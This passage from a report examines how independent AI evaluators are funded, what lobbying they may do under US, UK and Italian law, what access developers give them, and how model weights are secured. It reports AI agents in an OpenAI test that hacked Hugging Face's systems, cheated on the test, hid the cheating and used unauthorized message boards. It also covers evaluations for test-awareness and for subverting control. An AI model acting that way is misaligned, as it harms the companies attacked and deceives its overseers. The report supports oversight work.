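But the fund would itself become a powerful customer. An evaluator that disagreed with its approved methods might have nowhere else to sell its work, so it would matter a lot who appoints the fund's board. Koivula and Tlaie would give industry a voice in the fund but not control of it, though the Frontier Model Forum's role in starting the fund could let developers write its first rules. Because the fund would be voluntary, a developer unhappy with its assessments could also leave. If four developers contributed equally, the fund would then lose a quarter of its money. And the fund could pay an evaluator to test a model but could not make the developer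 grant access.

The fund's own legal form would affect how its grants count in an evaluator's public support test. If the fund were a new 501(c)(3) and four developers gave it $25 million each, the 2% limit would count only $2 million from each of them. Its public support would be 8%, below even the 10% minimum, and it would probably be a private foundation. Its grants would then face the 2% limit in the evaluator's test. The developers could avoid this by placing the fund inside an existing charity with broad support. The Forum's earlier AI Safety Fund was similarly run at first by an independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute. Grants from such a charity would count in full for the evaluator, provided that no developer had reserved its contribution for that evaluator. The tax rules would therefore favor the proposal's most important feature, that developers do not choose who tests them.

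If the Frontier Model Forum counted as a trade association under Italian law, no fund or evaluator it controlled could be an ETS.

### Governments as funders

Governments already pay for some outside evaluation. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its donors and works with it as a partner. METR also has a contract with the EU AI Office to help develop methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The contract is small enough that METR could afford to lose it.

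A government has less reason than a developer to want a favourable result, but it can still want one. Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their models in public services, and a minister who has promoted a model may not welcome a report that it is unsafe. A new government may also have different priorities, which can affect the budgets of public testing bodies too.

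The EU contract might also lead developers to share less with METR, even if METR kept their information confidential. METR needs their cooperation, but under the contract it advises the AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act against them.

A compulsory levy would fix some of the weaknesses of a voluntary pool. A government could charge every frontier developer a fee based on its spending and use the money to pay independent evaluators. No developer could stop paying because it disliked a report. In the United States, grants from the levy would also count in full toward an evaluator's public support, because they would come from the government. But the officials who distributed the money would have the power over evaluators that developers and wealthy donors have now, so evaluators would still need other sources of income to be able to criticize those officials.

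## What may an evaluator say about AI laws?

An evaluator of any legal form may publish findings relevant to a proposed law, and most may also advise officials about it. The rules for each form differ more when an evaluator urges lawmakers to vote for or against a bill, and they differ most when it backs a candidate.

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator finds that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The evaluator could publish the result, explain it to the officials who write safety rules, ask senators to vote for a bill that requires testing, or endorse the senator who sponsored it.

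| Legal form | Publish the finding | Advise officials | Urge a vote on the bill | Back the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a limit | No |
| UK charity | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it serves the charity's purposes and does not become its reason for existing | No |
| ETS | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it serves the body's general-interest work | No express ban, but working for a party could cost it its status |
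| Public body | If its government allows | Yes | Only through official channels | No |
| PBC | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a limit | Yes, within election law |

### How much a 501(c)(3) may lobby

In American tax law, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a 501(c)(3) does. The IRS judges this from all the circumstances, including money spent and staff and volunteer time. According to the Alliance for Justice's guide *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018), most tax practitioners consider 3–5% of an organization's activities safe. That suggests $300,000 to $500,000 a year for the invented evaluator, but this is a rough estimate because volunteers' work and social media posts count too. An organization can lose its tax exemption for a single year of excessive lobbying.

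Most 501(c)(3)s can replace this test with a spending limit by filing a short form, which lawyers call the 501(h) election. Venable LLP's *Lobbying* (2026) describes the default test as vague and the alternative as a mathematical formula. The formula, set out in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, allows an organization to spend on lobbying:

- 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its exempt purposes
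- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total lobbying limit of $1 million

With a budget of $10 million, the evaluator's limit is:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + (5% × $8.5 million) = $650,000

The evaluator may spend the whole $650,000 limit on direct lobbying, which means approaching legislators itself. Up to a quarter of that, or $162,500, may instead go to "grass-roots" lobbying, which means asking the public to press legislators. Unpaid volunteers' time does not count toward the limit, because this test measures only money.

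The developer's contract could raise the limit to $750,000 if the evaluator published the test, because the extra $2 million of spending would then serve the evaluator's exempt purpose. A confidential test that counted as unrelated business would not raise the limit.

An organization that exceeds its limit owes a tax of 25% of the excess. If the invented evaluator spent $800,000 on direct lobbying against a limit of $650,000, it would owe $37,500. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), it would lose its exemption only if its average spending over four years exceeded 150% of a limit. Its spending would have to average more than $975,000 a year on all lobbying or $243,750 a year on grass-roots lobbying.

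The election suits small and medium-sized evaluators best. The lobbying limit reaches its $1 million ceiling at a budget of $17 million, and Congress has not raised that ceiling since it created the election in 1976. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If it spent $35 million a year, the ceiling would be less than 3% of its budget. An evaluator of that size might be able to lobby more under the default test, but it would have to accept that test's uncertainty.

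An evaluator that fails the public support test could lose this freedom to lobby altogether because, as FindLaw explains, a private foundation owes tax if it spends anything on lobbying. Foundations also may not earmark grants for lobbying, but they may give a public charity general support, which it can spend as it likes.

### What counts as lobbying

Much of what evaluators tell governments is not lobbying under tax law. eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a Treasury regulation, defines lobbying for organizations that make the election. A message to a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Specific legislation includes bills and concrete proposals that nobody has introduced yet.

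A message to the public counts as lobbying only if it also encourages people to act, for example by asking them to contact their legislators or by printing a senator's telephone number. An evaluator could therefore publish an article that praises a pending bill and recommends that Congress pass it, and none of the cost would count as lobbying.

Advice on agency rules is not lobbying either. In one of the regulation's examples, a state passes a law on licensing day care, and an organization sends the responsible agency a detailed set of proposed rules. This does not count as lobbying because the rules are not legislation. An evaluator could do the same for an agency writing rules on AI testing.

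In another example, an organization writes safety standards for electrical wiring, which several states have turned into law. The cost of writing and publishing the standards does not count as lobbying, because the organization wrote them mainly to promote safety and professionals use them anyway. The travel and photocopying costs of lobbying states to adopt them do count. An evaluator that developed a standard for testing biological risk could divide its costs the same way.

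The regulation does not count nonpartisan analysis as lobbying. An evaluator may take a side on a bill, even in a report it sends to every senator, if the report sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The evaluator must also distribute the report broadly and must not directly urge readers to contact legislators. A one-page letter with the same conclusion but no analysis would be lobbying.

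The way an evaluator later uses such a report can also turn it into lobbying. Suppose the evaluator spends $400,000 on a report that supports a bill, and a month later mails it to the public with a request to write to their senators. The IRS could then count the whole $400,000 as grass-roots lobbying, which is more than twice the evaluator's limit for such lobbying. The evaluator can avoid this by first distributing the report widely without the request. A report that mentions no legislation does not carry this risk.

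Technical advice is also not lobbying if a legislative committee requests it in writing. A request from one senator's office is not enough, so if an aide reads an evaluator's newsletter and writes to ask for more information, a reply that supports a bill is lobbying unless it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis.

### METR's advice to the White House

In March 2025, METR answered a public request for ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) recommended that the government help developers improve their security, lead the creation of standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, and track how far AI was automating AI research. It also suggested preparing rules requiring developers to report large training runs and submit their safety plans to outside oversight.

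None of this was lobbying under the tax rules, because METR addressed the executive branch and supported no bill. Advice to executive officials counts as lobbying only if the officials may help formulate legislation and the adviser's main purpose is to influence that legislation. METR wrote that its proposals did not need "entirely new regulatory frameworks" and that federal agencies already had the necessary mechanisms.

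METR also supported a proposed binding rule that would make developers report on their largest models and computing clusters. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR called the plan valuable overall. This did not count as lobbying either. An American charity can therefore spend as much as it likes arguing for strict regulations, as long as an agency is making them under an existing law.

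### The Senate testimony of METR and Apollo

METR and Apollo Research, which was by then a company, gave evidence at the same Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. The witness list in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) put METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, on one panel.

The hearing followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Painter's testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. In his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on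 AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he thanked the senators for inviting him and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn called on Congress to consider requiring developers to accept embedded evaluators. He also recommended requirements to monitor AI systems and keep their written reasoning readable to humans.

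Any 501(c)(3) could give Painter's account of the incident without lobbying, because facts about an attack reflect no view on a bill. Hobbhahn's recommendations are a closer case, because a law requiring embedded evaluators is arguably a specific legislative proposal. But if the subcommittee had asked a charity in writing for such recommendations, the charity's answer would have fallen under the exception for technical advice. Sending the same text uninvited would have been direct lobbying, as in the regulation's example of unsolicited testimony.

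The exception would not cover what a charity did after the hearing. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced plans for a bill that would penalize developers whose AI agents commit hacking. If a charity wrote to other senators in support of that bill, it would have to count the money it spent doing so as lobbying spending.

Apollo Research also published three articles in favour of embedded evaluators between 29 September and 1 October, according to its blog. A 501(c)(3) could publish a similar series without using any of its lobbying limit, as long as it did not urge readers to press Congress for a particular law.

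While it was still part of a nonprofit, Apollo Research published *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), which praised parts of a defence bill that the House had passed and the Senate was about to consider. Posting the article online without a call to action was not lobbying under the 501(h) definitions. Sending it to Senate offices would have been lobbying, unless the article was thorough enough to qualify as nonpartisan analysis.

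The change of form matters more for how much senators should trust the advice. Laws that required monitoring and outside testing could bring Apollo customers and make its shareholders richer. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) argues for acting on the grounds that AI capabilities are advancing faster than alignment. That argument may well be right, and METR has also recommended outside verification of developers' claims. METR would also gain influence from such a law, but nobody could take a profit out of the organization.

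### Urging Congress to act

FAR.AI shows that a 501(c)(3) evaluator can go further than METR did. In September 2026, it signed a letter to US Senate leaders, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for a law that would let the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits of AI models, and leave states free to add stricter rules.

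The letter named no bill, but its requests were probably specific enough to count as direct lobbying. Signing it would still not be a problem for FAR.AI, because signing costs very little. If the hypothetical evaluator spent $5,000 of staff time on a similar letter, it would use less than 1% of its annual lobbying limit.

A charity that wants to lobby much more can work with a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit that pays no income tax on donations but whose donors cannot deduct them. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may support candidates as long as supporting candidates is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying partner of the research charity Center for AI Safety, also signed the letter.

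The invented evaluator could set up such a partner and share staff and offices with it, but the partner would need its own accounts and would have to pay its share of the costs. Any money the evaluator gave it for lobbying would count against the evaluator's own $650,000 limit, so the partner would need its own donors. The evaluator could not fund the partner's election work.

Founding a second charity would not let an evaluator lobby more, because the IRS adds together the lobbying of two 501(c)(3)s if one controls the other's decisions on legislation. The Supreme Court upheld the limits on charities' lobbying in 1983, partly because a charity could lobby through a 501(c)(4) instead.

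A PBC can lobby without a partner organization, but it cannot deduct the cost from its taxable income. Companies and nonprofits that employ regular lobbyists may also have to register them under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which has its own definition of lobbying and covers many contacts with executive branch officials.

### The ban on backing candidates

A 501(c)(3) may do a small amount of lobbying, but it may not support or oppose a candidate for public office at all. The ban covers statements as well as money, so an evaluator could not use its newsletter to endorse a candidate who sponsored a testing bill. If it did, it would owe a 10% tax on what it spent and could lose its tax exemption. Its researchers may campaign in their own time, as long as they do not use its money or appear to speak for it.

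Criticism of a politician's bill is harder to classify close to an election. The IRS considers whether a statement names a candidate, mentions the election or voting, or appears shortly before election day, and whether the organization regularly writes about the subject. An evaluator that criticized a senator's AI bill every time the Senate debated it would be fairly safe, while one that first criticized it a week before the 2026 midterms would be at greater risk.

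A PBC may endorse candidates and pay for its own advertisements about them, but American law forbids companies to donate to candidates for federal office. Few evaluators would want to take sides in an election, since a politician from the other party might dismiss everything they published afterwards.

### What British charities may campaign for

British charity law sets no spending limit on lobbying. Under the Charity Commission's guidance on campaigning, a charity may press for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purposes, but it may not have a political purpose or let political activity become the reason it exists. In the 1982 case *McGovern v Attorney General*, which also set the test for charitable research, the High Court refused charitable status to a trust founded by Amnesty International because its main aims included changing foreign laws and government decisions.

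A British evaluator could therefore spend £650,000 or more on promoting a testing law, as long as its trustees could show why this was a good way to advance its purpose. If it had found that developers ignored voluntary tests, it would have a strong case for spending part of its budget on a campaign to make the tests compulsory. If it stopped testing and only campaigned, it would no longer be acting as a charity.

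An educational charity has to be more careful, because its research should be balanced enough to let readers make up their own minds. In 2019 the Charity Commission formally warned the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, over a Brexit report it considered too political, but later withdrew the warning. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing its evidence and methods separately from its recommendations.

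A British charity may support a policy that a political party also supports, but never the party itself or a candidate. It can explain its findings to every party and comment on what their manifestos would mean for AI safety.

Election law also restricts both charities and companies. In the 12 months before a general election, an organization must register with the Electoral Commission before it spends more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning. This includes public activity that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence how they vote, even if it names no party. An advertising campaign for compulsory testing might qualify if one party supported the policy and another opposed it, but a technical report on a model normally would not.

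### What an ETS may campaign for

Italy's Third Sector Code limits who may be a Third Sector entity (ETS) more than what an ETS may say. Article 4 excludes political parties, political associations, trade unions and employers' associations. The Code has no equivalent of the American limit on lobbying.

An ETS may campaign for a law if doing so serves its general-interest activities and its civic, solidarity or social purposes. Article 5 lists promoting human, civil, social and political rights among these activities, so some bodies can make advocacy part of their main work. An Italian evaluator that registered only for scientific research should connect its advocacy to its findings, or add a suitable activity to its statute.

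The Code does not expressly forbid an ETS from endorsing a candidate. But an ETS must use its assets for its stated activities, so a donation to a party would be hard to defend. An evaluator that regularly worked for one party could also be treated as a political association and removed from the register.

### Public testing bodies

Public bodies have the closest contact with lawmakers but the least freedom to disagree with them openly. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants, who must serve governments of any party equally well. They can tell a minister privately that a bill is too weak, but they cannot campaign against it. Before a general election, they must also avoid announcements that could affect the result.

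In the United States, federal law restricts the use of public money to lobby Congress, especially for campaigns that ask the public to contact legislators. CAISI staff may answer a committee's questions and present the administration's position through official channels. The Hatch Act forbids them from using their official authority to influence an election.

Some of these limits also apply to private evaluators that receive federal money. A nonprofit generally may not spend a federal grant on lobbying, so if CAISI gave the invented evaluator $1 million for a study, the evaluator would have to pay for any lobbying from its other income and keep records showing that it did so.

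The EU AI Office is unusual because it is part of the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation. Its staff can help draft a law that a private evaluator could only ask for, though they too have a duty to be impartial.

### Subpoenas and threats to tax exemption

An evaluator can obey all these rules and still face pressure over its views. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Encode had supported Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring and campaigned for a California AI safety law. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the law. OpenAI replied that it was trying to find out who funded its critics and whether they were working with Musk.

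These were advocacy groups, not evaluators, and a company would have had no better protection from a subpoena. But responding to one takes lawyers' time, which is a heavy burden for an organization with a handful of staff. An evaluator also holds other developers' confidential information, so a broad demand for its messages could worry every developer it works with.

Only nonprofits can be threatened with the loss of tax exemption. In 2025 President Trump said that Harvard University would lose its exemption, and ordered the IRS to make sure that no tax-exempt organization was financing political violence. Neither step was aimed at AI evaluators. The law forbids a president from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and a charity can challenge the loss of its exemption in court. But an evaluator that relied on two donors could run short of money if either stopped giving before the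 court ruled.

New legislation could also put nonprofit evaluators at a disadvantage. The blogger ethanelasky reported in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (2026) that people involved in drafting a bill had discussed rules for government-licensed evaluators. Some versions would license only for-profit organizations, ban evaluators from taking money from funders with ties to developers, or make evaluators wait before hiring a developer's former staff. The blogger warned that such rules might exclude METR, Apollo and Transluce. This is a second-hand account of unpublished drafts, so the final text could be very different.

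If a bill did reserve licences for companies, a 501(c)(3) might want to use the self-defence exception to oppose it. The exception covers communications about a charity's existence, powers, duties or tax status, but not those about "merely the scope" of its future activities. A nonprofit without a licence could still test models, so the IRS might well decide that the bill affected only the nonprofit's future activities. The evaluator would be wise to count this work towards its $650,000 lobbying limit.

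### Do the rules silence evaluators?

The lobbying rules probably do little to stop evaluators from speaking about AI laws. The invented evaluator could employ two or three full-time policy staff within its lobbying limit, and neither METR's comments to agencies nor an invited appearance before a committee would count toward that limit. A charity that avoids Congress altogether is more cautious than the law requires, perhaps because the default test is vague or because it wants all parties to trust its results.

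Dependence on developers seems a more serious restraint. An evaluator that campaigns for a law developers oppose may worry, whatever its legal form, about losing access to their next models. Its contracts may also stop it from publishing its best evidence.

The Senate hearing offers some evidence on both sides. METR needs OpenAI's cooperation, yet Painter described the misconduct of OpenAI's agents in detail. The bluntest criticism of the companies came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and sits on Apollo's board. Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence, and that he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely. Legal form cannot explain why he was blunter than Painter, since both lead nonprofits. METR's need for access might explain it, although the two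 men also have different jobs and views.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, argued that outsiders had examined the Hugging Face attack only at OpenAI's discretion. They proposed a federal body that could compel developers to hand over documents and testify, and could bring in specialists such as METR. An evaluator working for such a body would have less reason to fear losing access for criticizing a developer.

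## What access do outside evaluators get, and can they hold model weights?

Outside evaluators get whatever access a developer agrees to give them, from using the public chatbot to working inside the company. Evaluators who worked with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 used the developers' own systems. As far as anyone has disclosed, they took away no copy of the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. The obstacles to a nonprofit holding weights are security and the developer's consent, since no rule of charity law prohibits it.

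### Six levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator can use | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model, with its usual filters | What ordinary users can get the model to do |
| Unreleased model | A version from before the launch, sometimes without filters | What the model can do, while there is time to fix it |
| Visible reasoning | The raw text the model writes while working on an answer | Whether it cheated or suspected a test |
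| Internal documents | Private risk reports, test results and data on AI use | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claims |
| Employee-like access | Staff, internal tools and models still in training | Whether the company does what it claims to do |
| Weights | The evaluator's own copy of the model | What the model can do after retraining, and what happens inside it |

An evaluator using the public interface can show that a model will do something dangerous, but not that it is unable to, because a refusal may come from a filter that a determined user could get around. This is why SecureBio learned much more from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual refusals.

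Developers usually hide a model's raw reasoning from customers. An evaluator who can read it may find that the model earned a high score by cheating, or behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Finding no sign of either is weaker evidence, because a model can also reason without writing its thoughts down.

An evaluator with access to internal documents can compare a developer's public claims with the evidence behind them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator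 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The private version and other internal data also affected METR's view of the risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Documents mostly describe how a company intends its safeguards to work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a reviewer who relies on documents has limited insight into how the safeguards perform under stress. An evaluator with employee-like access can question staff and attack the safeguards directly.

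Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the finished model, citing July's attack on Hugging Face as a recent example. Apollo argues that the problem behind the attack arose much earlier in development and that a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo would gain work if developers accepted this argument, but METR, which charges nothing, has reached a similar conclusion.

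Employee-like access helped METR study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

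The main estimate of the speed-up, based on a combined index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. An outsider could have estimated the trend in public benchmark scores, but would have struggled to say how much of it came from AI rather than from more staff or computing power.

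An evaluator with its own copy of the weights could retrain the model to see whether its safety training merely hides a dangerous ability, measure activity inside the model, and run as many tests as its computers allowed. It would learn nothing from the weights about whether the company's monitors work, so an evaluator worried about AI agents misbehaving inside the company would usually learn more from a few weeks at the company's offices.

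### How evaluators obtain access

Private evaluators have no general right to test an unreleased model, so they negotiate access with its developer. The law firm Neal & Leroy helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements behind its Frontier Risk Report. METR lists fifteen reports on models since March 2023, and developers cooperated in twelve of them. The other three concerned DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

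Public testing bodies also depend on developers' consent, unless a law lets them demand access. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

The agreement also determines which questions an evaluator may investigate. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, took part in a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

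Almost all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could therefore have missed much of what happened, even if they were right about everything they examined.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

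METR's company-level pilot, which led to its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four.

The companies could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication "as a notice rather than a request for approval", and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

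However, each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after reading an unflattering private report, the public might never have known. Each company could also remove or anonymize any of its non-public information. METR mentioned these redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgment was subjective.

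METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and was fairly reluctant to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

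Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons withholds information that a customer or a minister might reasonably want, such as which of the four had the worst monitoring. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer rules on disclosure in future.

METR's refusal of developers' money did not remove this pressure, because it will need access again for its next report.

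### Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarizes it, this commitment sets no minimum for what evaluators may see or publish.

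The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on the details. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the companies feared that evaluators' embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

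Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment and office space (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to terms quoted in a Ukrainian news article (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026), the METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

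Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the balance of power, because METR is at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank cannot remove its examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, also sets out common protocols on matters such as conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the settlement of disputes. The four evaluators have different jobs:

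- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them.
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring.
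- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR put into its study of research speed at Anthropic, but more time does not guarantee fuller access.

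Apollo works under what it calls "scoped rules of access". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the safety pilot. As a result, Apollo might not be able to tell whether the models could act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them doing so.

Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and many records of past training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

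In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI said it was fulfilling. That seems right, since the Accord's terms were less demanding than Altman's promise. He also considers Goodfire's role close to ordinary contract work.

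### What a developer may remove from a report

Publication terms vary even more than access terms. The table leaves out Goodfire, which has said only that it will publish findings as the work progresses, and METR's work at OpenAI, whose publication terms are less clear.

| Arrangement | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any non-public information about that company | That redactions affected its conclusions |
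| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Whether it considers the redactions justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
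| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's employee-like access at Anthropic comes with the strongest terms, which limit redactions to categories such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. These terms did not cover METR's November report on research speed, although some METR staff were at Anthropic for both projects. For that report, METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which allowed Anthropic to remove most of the key evidence. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

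Eight months earlier, the same kind of right had done much less damage. METR (2026) found five redactions in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that disclosing any of the redacted material would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

The subject of the study probably explains much of the difference. To judge how fast a developer is automating its own research, an evaluator needs the figures that competitors would most like to see. It needs fewer of them to judge whether a model might sabotage its users. A person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters that trade secrets and evidence about risk can overlap. A broad redaction right therefore does the most harm in studies of research speed, and a promise that the evaluator may publish its conclusions does not fully undo that harm.

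OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused and how the refusal limited its conclusions.

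This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken. But it weakens the evidence evaluators can get from talking with staff, which is one of the main advantages of working inside a company.

Under its agreement, Transluce cannot publish its results on internal-only models, which may be a developer's most capable ones. It will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on a serious finding, but the public will have to trust the committee's judgment.

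### Why developers keep the weights to themselves

A developer can cut off an evaluator's access to a model at any time, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights. Anyone who obtained the copy could run the model without the developer's filters and train it further to remove its refusals. A competitor could also acquire a product that was very expensive to develop.

A copy of a model's weights at an evaluator's office would give thieves a second target, probably an easier one. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Developers can make theft harder by limiting how quickly data can leave the computers that store the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying two terabytes would take about 18 days, and the developer might notice the theft in that time.

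METR's experience shows that even good security at a small organization can fail. METR uses six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by a codename. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. Staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials from approved devices, and outside experts test the defences at least once a year. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor found its security controls well designed on a particular date.

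In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key, a code that lets software use a developer's models. They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR found no evidence that they had reached sensitive information. A developer can cancel a stolen key to limit the loss to the credits already used, but neither METR nor the developer could have undone the copying of model weights.

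### What security would a nonprofit need?

RAND, an American research institute, has described five levels of security for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. An evaluator that held the weights of a frontier model would need to protect them about as well as the developer does, because a thief would choose the easier target.

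The evaluator would probably keep the weights on computers without an internet connection, in a guarded room that nobody could enter alone. It would have to vet its staff, watch for intruders day and night, and check every file that left the room. It would also need enough specialized chips to run the model.

If the invented evaluator hired ten security specialists at a total cost of $400,000 each per year, it would spend $4 million a year, or 40% of its budget, before it bought any equipment. A leak could also expose it to a lawsuit. Its trustees or directors could reasonably decide that the money would do more good if spent on tests.

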